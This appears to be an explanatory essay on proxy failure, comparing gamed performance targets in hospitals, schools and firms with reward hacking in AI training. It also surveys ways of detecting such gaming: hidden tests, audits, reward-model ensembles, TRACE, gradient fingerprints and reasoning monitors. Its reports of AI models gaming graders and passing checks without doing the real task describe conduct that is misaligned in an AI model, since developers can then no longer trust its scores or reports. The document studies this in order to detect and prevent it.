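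The estimate is reliable only if the change affects loyalty entirely through the measures in the formula, and if those measures still predict loyalty as they did before. Misleading headlines could break both conditions. They might annoy people in ways that no short-term measure captures, and a click on a misleading headline is a weaker sign of interest than the clicks in the old data. A company can find such failures by comparing its estimates with long-term results from completed experiments.

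Microsoft's Bing team checked its metrics against people's judgements of past experiments. *Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) describes a library of more than 100 experiments, each labelled by whether the change was good or bad for users. To choose the labels, a panel of specialists reviewed each case with the person who had run the experiment, using user studies and feedback as well as the existing metrics. The team couldn't base the labels on which changes it had released, because it released some for technical reasons and ran some experiments only to learn about users.

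The team then scored each metric by the share of experiments in which it moved significantly in the direction matching the label. Suppose that in 100 experiments, metric A moves significantly in only 5 but matches the label every time, while metric B matches it in 40 and contradicts it in 10. A scores 5% and B scores 40%. This scoring method makes sense for analysts who can look at other metrics when B seems wrong. It would be a risky way to choose a measure for a bonus, because teams would have a reason to look for more changes like the 10 where B contradicted the label.

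Sessions per user had the lowest score of the common metrics that Dmitriev and Wu compared, although Bing had made it a key criterion. It scored low because it rarely changed, not because it had misled anyone. Few people switch search engines during a short experiment. The number of queries per user matched the labels better when the team counted a decrease as an improvement, which fits what happened during the Bing bug.

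Small changes to a metric could greatly improve its agreement with the labels. One metric recorded how long users took to click on a result. When the team counted only clicks after which the user stayed away from Bing for at least 30 seconds, the number of matches with the labels tripled and the number of contradictions stayed the same. The library is also biased, because the team picked experiments that seemed interesting and the panel saw the existing metrics. Dmitriev and Wu therefore encourage analysts to repeat their tests on a random sample of experiments.

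Chou and colleagues, most of whom worked at Netflix, evaluated each rule for deciding what to launch by its *cumulative returns*, the total gain in the company's main long-term measure if the rule had decided every past experiment. In the imaginary streaming service, a rule that launches every change that raises clicks would launch all four, for a total gain of 0.5 percentage points. A rule that also blocked misleading headlines would gain 0.7. Clicks are therefore still somewhat useful for approving changes one at a time, even though using them to choose only one change would select the worst of the four.

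Calculating these returns from the same data used to choose the winners exaggerates them, because some winners won by chance. Chou and colleagues avoided this by splitting the users in each experiment into groups. They used the rule to choose a winner from all the groups but one, measured the winner's effect in the group left out, and repeated this for each group in turn.

The researchers applied the method to 123 Netflix experiments. The existing rule launched the version with the largest significant gain in an old proxy. One alternative used a new proxy in the same way. A second chose the version with the largest gain in the new proxy, provided either proxy had changed significantly. The second alternative would have increased cumulative returns by about 33%, and Netflix adopted it. The evidence was suggestive but not conclusive, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09, and the researchers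 had also tried other rules that they did not report in detail. The two alternatives performed about equally when the data were split, but the second would have seemed far better without splitting.

### Guardrails can give false alarms

Microsoft often uses page load time as a guardrail metric, according to *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017). Teams can accept a slight slowdown, since almost any new feature adds some, but they generally can't release a change that causes a large one.

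In one experiment, links on the MSN home page were changed to open in a new browser tab, and the average loading time rose by more than 8%. Users of the old version returned to the home page with the back button, which reloaded it quickly from the browser's memory. Users of the new version still had the home page open in another tab, so these quick reloads disappeared from the average. Losing them can raise the average even if no page loads more slowly. For example, if eight loads take 2 seconds each and two take 1 second, the average is 1.8 seconds, but without the two quick loads it is 2 seconds.

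A similar problem affects rates. When Microsoft moved a group of links higher up the MSN page, the share of views that led to a click fell by 40%. Clicks on those links rose by 74%, but views of them rose by 200%. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend always reporting the top and bottom of a ratio separately. Doing so would also have exposed the stricter return policy in the imaginary shop.

### Checking a model during training

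Developers can keep some tests out of the reward. Suppose a coding model earns reward for passing 15 tests on each task, and the developers keep another 5 hidden. If its pass rate on the rewarded tests climbs from 60% to 90% while its pass rate on the hidden tests stays at 60%, it has probably learned something that works only on the rewarded tests. Hidden tests can't reveal a fault that their author never thought of, though, and the same person often writes both sets.

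When no program can test an answer, developers can use a separate grader kept out of training. This grader may still share the training grader's errors, as Gao and colleagues' gold reward model may have done. Human readers can notice problems that nobody planned for, as GPT-4o's expert testers partly did, but their doubts are useful only if the developers act on them.

Without an outside check, developers mostly watch the average reward and the KL divergence from the starting model. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, argues that these two curves don't show when a model starts getting worse. Both can keep rising after the target has peaked, as they did in the earlier best-of-n example. Bajaj relies on Gao and colleagues' experiments and describes their gold score as human preference, although it came from a reward model. This mistake doesn't affect the argument about the curves.

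Moya and colleagues prove a broader version for automatic checkers. Suppose a checker has passed 1,000 answers. They might all be correct, or 300 might be wrong in ways the checker can't detect. The checker gives the same marks either way, so training runs the same way and leaves the same records. A program with no other information about which answers are correct can't distinguish the two cases from those records. Someone who works through an answer and finds a mistake adds information that the records lack.

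The researchers then tested how much audits could help. They trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to a set of rules, but the checker looked at only the last two digits. Each question included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the checker passed 99.4% of answers to new questions, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the passing answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% were correct. Auditing every passing answer raised this to only 97.2%. Real audits would probably help less, because this task offered one obvious way to cheat and the auditors made no mistakes.

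### How many answers to audit

If a share p of passing answers are wrong, the chance that n random passes contain no wrong ones is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, an auditor needs this to be 5% or less:

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

| Share of passes that are false | Passes to audit | Time at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | About 20 hours |
| 1% | 299 | About 100 hours |
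| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 1,000 hours |

Dividing 3 by the share of passes that are false gives roughly the number of passes an auditor must check for a 95% chance of finding at least one false pass. This assumes that the auditor picks passes at random and recognises every false one. When 5% of passes are false, an auditor who misses half of the false ones must check 119 passes instead of 59.

If an audit of 59 passes finds no false ones, that is good evidence that fewer than 5% of passes are false, but not that none are. Detecting a change takes a much larger sample. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the share of false passes had doubled from 5% to 10%, a developer would need to audit about 430 passes at each of two points in training. Frequent small audits can therefore catch a common kind of cheating but may miss a gradual rise in false passes.

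Auditors should check failures as well, because a test can reject correct answers. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems with automatic tests for judging a model's solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models often failed to solve, or 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions, so some of the models' apparent failures were faults in the tests.

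The sample was not random, so the 59.4% can't be generalised to the rest of the problems. It also doesn't measure how often the tests accepted wrong solutions. To find that out, auditors would need to check the solutions that passed. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

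### How an audit measure wears out

An audit measure becomes an ordinary proxy once somebody rewards good results on it. If a state began paying schools for gains on NAEP, teachers would have a reason to study its questions and practise its format. The lack of school-level scores would slow this down, but the state could no longer assume that a rise meant better reading. When Moya and colleagues used their audits to correct the model, the audits also became part of the training signal. Training would then favour any wrong answers that the auditors missed, so a developer using this method would need a separate audit to check the result.

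Using the audit measure to choose between options has a similar effect, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which answers 80% of questions correctly, and gives each version a hidden test of 100 questions. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 87% by luck alone. The developer would release the top-scoring version expecting an improvement of 7 percentage points and get none. Scoring the chosen version once on new questions would reveal this. If a disappointing result leads the developer to test more versions on the same questions, those questions become part of the selection too.

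## What traces does gaming leave when the target cannot be measured?

Some organisations and AI developers have no audit measure, or can use one only on a small sample. They can still look for signs of gaming in the results, or in how people and models produce them, by comparing what they see with what they would expect from honest work. Their conclusions therefore depend on what they assume honest work looks like.

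### Results just inside the limit

In 2001 the English health service began publishing star ratings for its hospitals and other services. Each rating summarised about 50 measures and gave priority to a few key targets. Managers whose figures were poor risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined what happened to the figures.

Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, before the ratings, some managed only 40%. The ratings made this a key target in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

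Without gaming, the number of calls should fall fairly smoothly as response times get longer. These invented figures show what an inspector might find instead:

| Response time | Calls expected | Calls recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7 minutes | 100 | 101 |
| 7 to 8 minutes | 90 | 138 |
| 8 to 9 minutes | 80 | 31 |
| 9 to 10 minutes | 70 | 70 |

There are 48 more calls than expected just inside the limit and 49 fewer just outside it. Either crews reached those patients faster or someone changed the times. Crews who drove faster would save a minute on some calls and three on others, so the extra calls would be spread across several rows. A spike right at the limit is therefore better evidence of changed records than of faster driving. The Commission for Health Improvement, which inspected health services, found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to less than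 eight minutes.

Hospital emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours. Waiting times also peaked at four hours, though much less sharply. This peak is weaker evidence of false records, because hospital staff can watch the clock and decide what to do with a patient at three hours and 50 minutes, whereas an ambulance crew has much less control over when it arrives.

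Other kinds of gaming produce no pile-up. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Some ambulance services allegedly moved their depots from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people in eight minutes. One large hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years. Staff had recorded the harm on clinical incident forms, but someone who looked only at waiting times for new patients would have seen an improvement.

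### Shorter waits and fewer deaths

Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was real. According to official figures for 2004–05, 96% of emergency patients were within the four-hour limit, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been. However, later research found that the four-hour target had helped patients.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) analysed 24.7 million emergency visits between April 2011 and March 2013 and found a very large spike in patients leaving just before four hours. A major American hospital without a four-hour target had no such spike.

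They first checked whether staff had changed the recorded times. In honest records, each final digit from 0 to 9 should be about equally common, but someone who invents times will probably favour some digits. This test suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of records. Hospitals paid large fines for missing the target, and 23% of them missed it by less than two percentage points in 2011–12. If these hospitals had been willing to falsify records freely, they could have avoided the fines by changing a few more records.

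The researchers then used the spike to estimate the target's effect. They fitted a smooth curve to the waiting times that the target was unlikely to affect, below three hours and above 400 minutes. They extended the curve across the gap to estimate how many patients would have left at each time without the target. By this estimate, the target cut waits by an average of 21 minutes for the patients it affected. Patients who would otherwise have stayed beyond four hours but left before the limit saved an average of 59 minutes.

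Deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among the affected patients. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), the published version of the study, gives the same estimate. The reduction was 3% after a year, partly because more patients in this group would have died by then anyway.

Patients who wait longer tend to be sicker, so comparing death rates on either side of four hours would have given a biased estimate. The researchers instead assumed that the patients who left earlier because of the target were typical of those who would have stayed beyond four hours without it. They tested this with characteristics that the target can't change, such as age, and found little difference.

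The researchers also assumed that the target had no effect on patients with much shorter or longer waits. If doctors had neglected new arrivals to treat people approaching four hours, the method could have missed the harm, although they present evidence against this. The estimate also treats staffing and computer systems as fixed, so it doesn't cover everything that hospitals changed when the target was introduced.

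Some of the response does look like gaming. Doctors admitted more patients to meet the target, and these extra patients received little treatment once admitted. Government payments to hospitals for inpatients rose by about 5%. But deaths fell most among the groups of patients whose waits fell most, not among those whose admissions rose most. This suggests that shorter waits saved lives, although the comparison between groups is not causal, according to VoxEU's summary of the research.

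A pile-up shows that people are responding to a limit, but finding out whether their response does harm requires looking at what happens to the patients.

### Suspicious answers in Chicago classrooms

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and school administrators in Chicago who had cheated on pupils' multiple-choice tests, for example by changing the pupils' answers. They had every answer given by pupils in the third to seventh grades from 1993 to 2000. They didn't have the answer sheets, so they couldn't look for rubbed-out answers and used two other indicators.

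One indicator was a large gain in a class's scores followed by a small gain or a fall. If a teacher changes the answers, pupils don't know any more than before, so the gain should disappear the next year. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest) and calculated:

(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class that ranks 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 1.71. If a talented teacher produces the same gain and the pupils keep most of it, the class might rank 0.60 the next year and score 1.06. A class that ranks 0.50 in both years scores 0.50.

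The other indicator was suspicious patterns of answers. Jacob and Levitt combined four signs:

- many pupils giving the same answers to a run of consecutive questions, when their past results made this unlikely
- pupils in a class giving unusually similar answers across the whole test
- answers that are much more similar on some questions than on others
- pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong, compared with others who had the same total score

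Honest classes can show either indicator by chance, so the researchers looked at how often both appeared. They assumed the relationship between the two would be the same among all honest classes, however suspicious their answers. They measured this relationship among classes with moderately suspicious answers, where cheating was probably rare, and used it to predict the results for the most suspicious classes if those classes were honest.

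Suppose 500 of 10,000 classes have highly suspicious answers. The relationship predicts that 30 of these will also have a large gain that disappears, but 130 do. About 100 classes, or 1% of the total, have probably cheated. The calculation doesn't identify which 100 of the 130 they are.

With this method, Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred in 1.1% to 2.1% of classes on a given test, depending on how strictly they defined suspicious results. Each year, an estimated 3.4% to 5.6% of classes had cheating on at least one of four tests. These are probably underestimates. When the researchers simulated cheating by correcting six answers for half of a class, their method caught it less than 60% of the time. When they corrected three answers for a quarter of a class, it caught the cheating only 4% of the time.

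An honest teacher who spent months on fractions might produce both indicators, because the pupils would then do unusually well on the same questions. Jacob and Levitt checked for this and found that the questions with the most similar answers were no more likely to test the same skill in suspect classes than in other classes.

Cheating also increased where the reward for it increased. From 1996 Chicago put schools on probation if too few pupils reached the national standard in reading, and it later began holding back pupils with low scores. Suspected cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classes, which had the most to lose, but not in average or high-achieving ones. It was also less common in mixed-grade classes, where pupils took different tests and changing their answers was more work.

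The best evidence came in 2002, when the city let the researchers choose classes to take another test a few weeks after the official one, under conditions that prevented cheating. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (2003) puts the number of classes at 117. The table shows their average gain in reading since the previous year:

| Classes | Gain on the official test | Gain on the retest |
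|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and a large gain | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without a large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain and normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The average reading gain across the city was 14.3. Classes with large gains but normal answers kept those gains, so a large gain alone was not a sign of cheating. The classes in the second row had apparently cheated to turn a poor year into an ordinary one, so an official who investigated only surprisingly good results would have missed them.

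### Traces in a reward model's scores

AI developers have far more detailed records than schools do. They can save every answer and score, and every change to the model. But Moya and colleagues proved that these records alone can't show whether an automatic checker has accepted wrong answers, or which ones.

A useful detector therefore needs something else, such as labelled examples of cheating or an assumption about how cheating differs from honest work. Pan and colleagues' anomaly test, for instance, compared an agent with one that people already trusted.

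One approach is to train several reward models and see whether they disagree. Suppose five models score two answers:

| | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 7.1, 6.9, 7.0, 7.2, 6.8 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Answer B | 9.5, 9.0, 4.0, 3.5, 9.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 |

The averages are the same, but the models give B conflicting scores, so some of those scores are probably wrong. A developer could have a person check B, or train on the lowest of the five scores so that an answer has to score well with every model. According to Wang and colleagues, Coste and colleagues found that using groups of reward models substantially reduced overoptimisation in both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

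This works only if the models make different mistakes. If all five learned from the same readers that longer answers are better, they will all give a padded answer a high score, and the developer will see no disagreement. Moya and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence that errors can remain after the reward is improved in this way.

Developers can also test what a reward model responds to. Wang and colleagues describe "evaluator stress tests", in which a program changes an answer's formatting, separately damages its meaning, and compares the effects on the score. For example, if removing the headings lowers the score by 2 points but inserting a factual error lowers it by only 0.3, recent gains in the score may have come mostly from formatting. Developers can run the test without access to the reward model's internal workings, but they have to know which features to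 change. The test would not have revealed the reward for mentioning goblins unless someone had thought to remove those mentions.

A third method is to examine how the reward model represents answers. Before scoring an answer, a reward model converts it into a long list of numbers, called its *internal representation*, and similar answers usually get similar lists. InfoRM is a type of reward model designed to keep only the information relevant to people's preferences. In its developers' experiments, overoptimisation was associated with outliers, which are answers whose lists are far from those of ordinary answers. A rising number of outliers during training could therefore be a warning of overoptimisation.

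Treating outliers as gamed answers assumes that gamed answers are unusual and good ones are not. An original solution to a hard problem might also be an outlier, and a flattering answer might not be if flattery was common in the answers the developer started with. Outlier detection is therefore better for choosing which answers to read than which to punish.

### How soon a model could have answered

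A model that has found a shortcut may still write pages of plausible reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) proposes TRACE, a test that cuts the reasoning short at several points, makes the model answer immediately and checks whether the answer passes the grader.

Suppose a question accidentally includes the answer. The table shows how often two imaginary models would pass:

| Share of reasoning kept | Solves the problem | Copies the answer |
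|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 90% |
| 40% | 15% | 91% |
| 60% | 40% | 92% |
| 80% | 80% | 93% |
| 100% | 95% | 94% |

Both models pass about equally often with their full reasoning, so the final score doesn't distinguish them. But averaged over the five points, the honest model passes 47% of the time and the copying model 92%.

TRACE assumes that cheating takes less reasoning than solving the problem. This is reasonable when the answer has leaked or the grader accepts a simple trick, but less so when a model needs hours to find a bug in the scoring program. A model may also answer an easy question with little reasoning, which would look like cheating unless the test accounted for the question's difficulty.

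Another method uses the *gradient* of a piece of reasoning, which is how each of the model's parameters would have to change to make the model more likely to write it. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) compresses this gradient into a short list of numbers, a "fingerprint", and uses it to judge whether the model was cheating. This works only if cheating and honest reasoning have different fingerprints even when they read alike.

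In tests on mathematics, coding and logic, the fingerprint method detected cheating better than TRACE and a program that read the reasoning. The reported improvement of more than 25% is relative, so it could mean an increase from 60% to 75%. The researchers also used fingerprints to choose which of a model's answers to train it on, which reduced cheating and improved performance on the real task. The method needs access to the model's parameters, so outside testers can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's website.

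The most direct method is to read what the model writes while it works. Wang and colleagues describe experiments by Baker and colleagues in which monitors that read coding models' reasoning caught more cheating than monitors that saw only the models' actions. Weaker models could sometimes monitor stronger ones. However, new models may not all be equally easy to read. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable.

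### Detection on a laptop

Having a large language model read every record is expensive, so Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, built a much smaller detector with about 14 million parameters. They trained it on a laptop in 15 hours, using Terminal-Wrench, a collection of records of AI agents working on computer tasks, labelled to show which agents cheated.

The detector converts each record into a point, and training moves the points for records with similar labels closer together. A simple formula then uses the point's position to estimate the chance that the agent cheated. The researchers tested the detector on tasks that were not used in training.

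When the researchers set the detector to wrongly flag 5% of honest records, it caught 83% of the cheating. A large language model acting as a judge caught 71% at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers estimate that the judge costs about a cent per record and the detector about a ten-thousandth of a cent. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the judge's is a company's price and the detector's covers only electricity.

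The detector relied heavily on what the agents wrote about their work. When the researchers removed this text and left only the agents' commands and the computer's output, the detector caught 9% of the cheating. A new version trained without the text caught 23%. It often recognised agents that had searched for the files used to check their work, but missed those whose commands looked like ordinary exploration. The large judges also did worse without the text, but still caught 44%.

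The data may make detection look easier than it would be in practice. The agents cheated because they were told to, and their records originally included that instruction. A simple program that counted words in the first two steps could identify these records almost perfectly, so a language model rewrote the agents' messages to remove references to cheating. Belenky and colleagues still found references in 1,246 of the 3,632 rewritten records and removed those records.

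The detector may also have learned to recognise the rewriting, since the description of the data mentions rewriting only for records of cheating. Removing the agents' text would remove this clue too, so the drop from 83% to 9% doesn't show whether the detector relied on the agents' reasoning or on the style of the rewriting. Testing the detector on unrewritten messages from agents that cheated without being told to would help distinguish these explanations.

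### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the time that it raises an alarm. Suppose a developer runs a model 10,000 times and it games the grader in 2% of runs. A detector catches 90% of the gamed runs and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones:

| | Gamed | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

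Only 180 of the 670 alarms, or about 27%, are correct. The detector wrongly flags a small share of honest runs, but there are 49 times as many honest runs as gamed ones.

The proportion of correct alarms therefore depends on how common gaming is. If 30% of runs were gamed, about 89% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If 0.1% were gamed, fewer than 2% would be correct. About a third of the records Belenky and colleagues used involved cheating, so roughly 89% of their detector's alarms would be correct on such data. If 2% of runs were gamed and the error rates stayed the same, only about 25% would be correct.

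Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few gamed runs. If the imaginary detector caught every gamed run but still flagged 5% of honest ones, 29% of its alarms would be correct. If it still caught 90% but flagged only 0.5% of honest runs, 79% would be correct. Requiring two detectors to agree can have a similar effect. If each has the original error rates and their mistakes are independent, about 87% of the runs that both flag will be gamed, but the number of gamed runs missed will rise from 20 to 38. Two detectors that read the same reasoning may well make the same mistakes, in which case the second adds little.

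A detector that is usually wrong about individual runs can still help to estimate how common gaming is. In this example it flags 6.7% of all runs. If the developer knows its error rates, the share of gamed runs is:

(6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 2%

Jacob and Levitt's estimate for Chicago also relied on finding more suspicious results than chance would produce. Such estimates are sensitive to the false alarm rate, though. If the detector flags 6% of honest runs, the same 6.7% means only about 0.8% of runs are gamed.

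Checking flagged runs also finds more gaming than checking runs at random. About 27 of every 100 flagged runs will be gamed, compared with about two of every 100 chosen at random. The developer should still check some unflagged runs, or they will never find the kinds of cheating that the detector can't detect.

False alarms matter more when someone's job is at stake. In Jacob and Levitt's simulations, their method wrongly flagged excellent teachers as cheats only 2% of the time, and caught crude cheats with the same gains just over half the time. If 1,000 classes had gains of this size and teachers had cheated in 50 of them, the method would flag about 25 cheats and 19 excellent teachers. Chicago began disciplinary action only after the retests.

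## How far do the two fields share a problem, and which remedies carry over?

Bonus schemes and AI rewards go wrong in similar ways. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that the same mechanism causes both, and that it also operates in evolution and in the brain. They call the result *proxy failure*. If they are right, managers and AI developers can learn from each other's mistakes. But a remedy may work in only one field if it depends on something the other lacks, such as fear of losing a job.

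### One mechanism or several?

In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, who feared an outbreak of plague, began paying for dead rats. When the corpses piled up, they paid for tails instead. People delivered thousands of tails, but tailless rats soon appeared in the city, perhaps because catchers had let them go to breed. Some people also farmed rats. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless animals and the rat population surged.

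John and colleagues claim that whenever a principal rewards or selects agents on an imperfect proxy, pressure develops that pushes the proxy away from the target. Their two conditions are that the proxy has consequences for the agents, such as pay, promotion or survival, and that there are many ways to raise it, which don't all serve the target equally well. In Hanoi, killing a rat produced a tail and reduced the number of rats. Farming rats produced tails but added rats, while clearing rubbish might have reduced their number without producing a tail. The bounty therefore gave people a reason to farm rats but none to clear rubbish.

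Proxy failure does not require intent. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they can feed, and the newborns race to reach a teat. In one observation, 18 newborns competed for 13 teats. Speed serves as a proxy for health, but these animals have evolved exceptionally strong forearms, so a newborn with strong arms and an otherwise weak body can beat a healthier one. Training can favour a high-scoring trick in an AI model in much the same way.

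The theory is hard to refute because pressure can explain why a proxy separates from its target, and any case where they stay together can be explained by something holding that pressure back. John and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal model of the shared mechanism, and that existing models tend to apply to only one field. They also suggest that proxy failure is more likely in complex systems, because these offer more ways to raise the proxy, but they say this hypothesis still needs rigorous testing. An experiment could test it by giving the same agents more and more ways to raise a score, much as Wang and Huang proposed doing with an AI system's tools.

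Even if failures in the two fields shared a mechanism, the same remedies might not work for both. John and colleagues treat Manheim and Garrabrant's four types of failure as variants of one process, but the variants need different remedies. A firm that keeps promoting lucky salespeople can average their results over several quarters, but averaging the count of rat tails over several months wouldn't have stopped people from farming rats for the bounty.

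### Whose goal has failed?

The journal published 20 commentaries with the article, and several questioned how it assigns goals. A peacock's long tail is supposed to show a peahen that he is healthy. Nonacs objected that a peahen who chooses an attractive tail may not be making a mistake even if it is a poor sign of health, because her sons will inherit it and find mates more easily. Pernu pointed out that an addictive drug is a success for the dopamine system. He wanted to replace talk of goals and agents with the language of control engineering.

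John and colleagues replied that proxy failure always depends on whose goal is being considered, and that there is no single correct goal. They concede a lot here, because almost any behaviour can then count as a failure or a success. The problem is smaller in management and AI, where somebody can usually say what they wanted, but it remains. Meta's extra token use was waste if the company wanted better software, but partly useful if it wanted training data. A flattering chatbot fails a user who needs good advice, but it may suit a company that wants people to keep using it.

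The theory also gives a reason for optimism, because pressure at the top limits proxy failure at every level below. John and colleagues call this a *proxy cascade*. For example, if a sales department rewards staff for making calls, and the calls stop producing sales, the firm loses money. Its managers then have a reason to change the measure, and if they don't, the firm may go bankrupt.

Competition helps only if it rewards the real goal. Wells Fargo kept its sales goals for well over a decade in a competitive market and abolished them in the year that regulators fined it. Users liked OpenAI's flattering update in tests, so competition for users might have favoured it. Another commentator, Watve, described a case in which nobody involved has a reason to object, because journals and the researchers who publish in them both gain when a journal's impact factor (a measure of how often people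 cite it) goes up.

### When does maximising a proxy do harm?

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth adopts the term "proxy failure" and works out when it will happen. Despite his title, he accepts that proxies can be useful when the target is too complicated to measure. He starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete objectives, but objects that it excludes any target with a limit to how bad it can get. A proxy can surely do harm in those cases too.

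In his main example, the target is the sum of happiness (x) and beauty (y), and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. The best outcome is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Suppose two towns face these limits, and officials in both can measure only happiness, so they raise it as far as possible. They end up with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty:

| Starting point | Total at the start | Total after maximising happiness |
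|---|---|---|
| 2 of each | 4 | 4.25 |
| 3 of each | 6 | 4.25 |

The same policy slightly helps one town and does serious harm to the other, which had more to lose.

Neth offers two conditions to replace the theorem's condition. Under *Minimal Balance*, the best outcome includes more than the minimum amount of something that the proxy leaves out. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome, because it reduces everything left out to the minimum. Both towns meet this condition. Under *Actual Balance*, the proxy leaves out something that is now above its minimum, and reducing it to the minimum would make things worse than they are now, whatever else improved. Maximising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. Only the town that starts with 3 of each meets this condition.

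*Actual Balance* comes close to assuming its conclusion. If losing all of something would outweigh any possible gain, a process that eliminates it is bound to do harm. The more doubtful claim is that everything left out of the proxy falls to its minimum, which requires that resources spent on anything omitted could raise the proxy instead. A teacher whose lessons in reasoning also improve pupils' basic skills has no reason to drop those lessons to prepare for a test. The result also describes only where the process ends, not how soon the harm begins.

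Neth uses the same model to judge whether a better measure is worth adopting. A town that maximises happiness ends up about 2.4 below the best possible total. If measuring and pursuing the full target would reduce the total by less than that, the town should do it.

The model leaves out uncertainty and strategic behaviour. It therefore applies equally well to a university department that chases publications and to an AI system, but it can't show whether the differences between them matter.

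### How employees differ from models

People have motives and norms of their own. Many call handlers would rather help a caller than hang up, even if hanging up pays slightly better. John and colleagues describe encouraging such motives as a remedy available only with humans. A clear purpose can motivate staff and make them more alert to new ways a measure might fail. However, rewards can weaken these motives. Teachers or doctors whose work is closely measured may lose the will to do the parts that nobody counts.

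A language model also brings what it has learned from human writing to its training, and Anthropic's changes to its model's instructions affected how far the model's misbehaviour spread. But developers can't rely on this earlier learning to resist a faulty reward, because training on the reward can change what the model has learned. This difference seriously weakens the comparison between organisations and AI systems, particularly for remedies that depend on goodwill.

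Firms choose whom to keep as well as how to pay them, so it matters less that training changes the model itself while pay only gives an employee a reason to act. Suppose 20 of a firm's 100 salespeople are willing to fake sales and always meet their goals, while half the honest ones miss theirs. Each year the firm dismisses everyone who missed and hires replacements, 20% of whom are willing to cheat. After one year 28 of the 100 will be willing to cheat, and after two years about 35, although no individual has changed. Training selects among a model's possible answers in a similar way, but much faster.

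Developers can also set a model the same task 1,000 times, remove one clue and try again, or compare versions saved during training. A manager can't put the same banker through the same year under two bonus schemes. This difference makes AI failures easier to study but doesn't remove the pressure that causes them. Moya and colleagues proved that even complete training records may not be enough to identify which answers are wrong. Large organisations can get some of the same evidence by running randomised experiments, as Bing did. So this difference, too, mostly changes the scale of the problem.

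Finally, a person can object, refuse or face punishment. A banker can report a manager who demands impossible sales, and knows that forging a signature could lead to prosecution. Fear of punishment can stop an employee from cheating before anyone checks the work. A model has no career or savings to lose, so any legal liability falls on the people and companies that build or use it. A penalty affects a model only if its developer builds the penalty into training or otherwise teaches the model to take account of it, so remedies that depend on deterrence carry over poorly.

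### Stopping early

MIT Sloan Management Review's *What AI Can Teach Us About Designing Better KPIs* recommends four machine-learning techniques to managers who set key performance indicators. One is *early stopping*. Engineers train an image classifier on one set of photographs, test it regularly on another, and stop training when errors on the second set start to rise, even if errors on the first are still falling.

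Engineers use this technique against *overfitting*, in which a model learns accidental features of its examples. If all the dogs in the training photographs are on grass and all the cats are indoors, the model may learn to recognise grass. The article treats overfitting as a version of Goodhart's law. It quotes the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who made the same connection in his 2022 essay *Too Much Efficiency Makes Everything Worse* and thinks the pattern occurs "almost everywhere".

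The two problems overlap but can need different remedies. More varied photographs should fix the dog-and-cat classifier, because its labels are correct. More examples of the same kind won't fix a reward model that has learned readers' preference for confident answers. Testing on new questions won't expose that fault if the same reward model scores the answers. Early stopping prevents overoptimisation only when someone has a separate measure of the target.

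The article also describes a rise, a plateau and then a dramatic decline as the usual pattern, but Karwowski and colleagues saw the target rise and then fall in only about a fifth of their simulations.

When developers do have a separate measure, the evidence for early stopping is good. Gao and colleagues' gold scores peaked and then fell, so stopping near the peak would have kept most of the benefit. The evidence from management consists of examples. Intel stopped treating clock speed as its main measure of a processor after finding that faster chips overheated, used too much power and brought diminishing performance gains. Amazon changed its main financial measure from profit margins to free cash flow per share in 2004. Both decisions may have been wise, but the article doesn't compare their results with what would have happened otherwise.

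Neth considers a rougher rule of stopping when things seem to be getting worse, even if nobody can say by how much, and then building a better proxy. This is easier to follow than a rule that requires exact measurement, but it can fail if the harm is delayed or has another cause. For example, a school's results may fall because of a flu outbreak rather than a new bonus.

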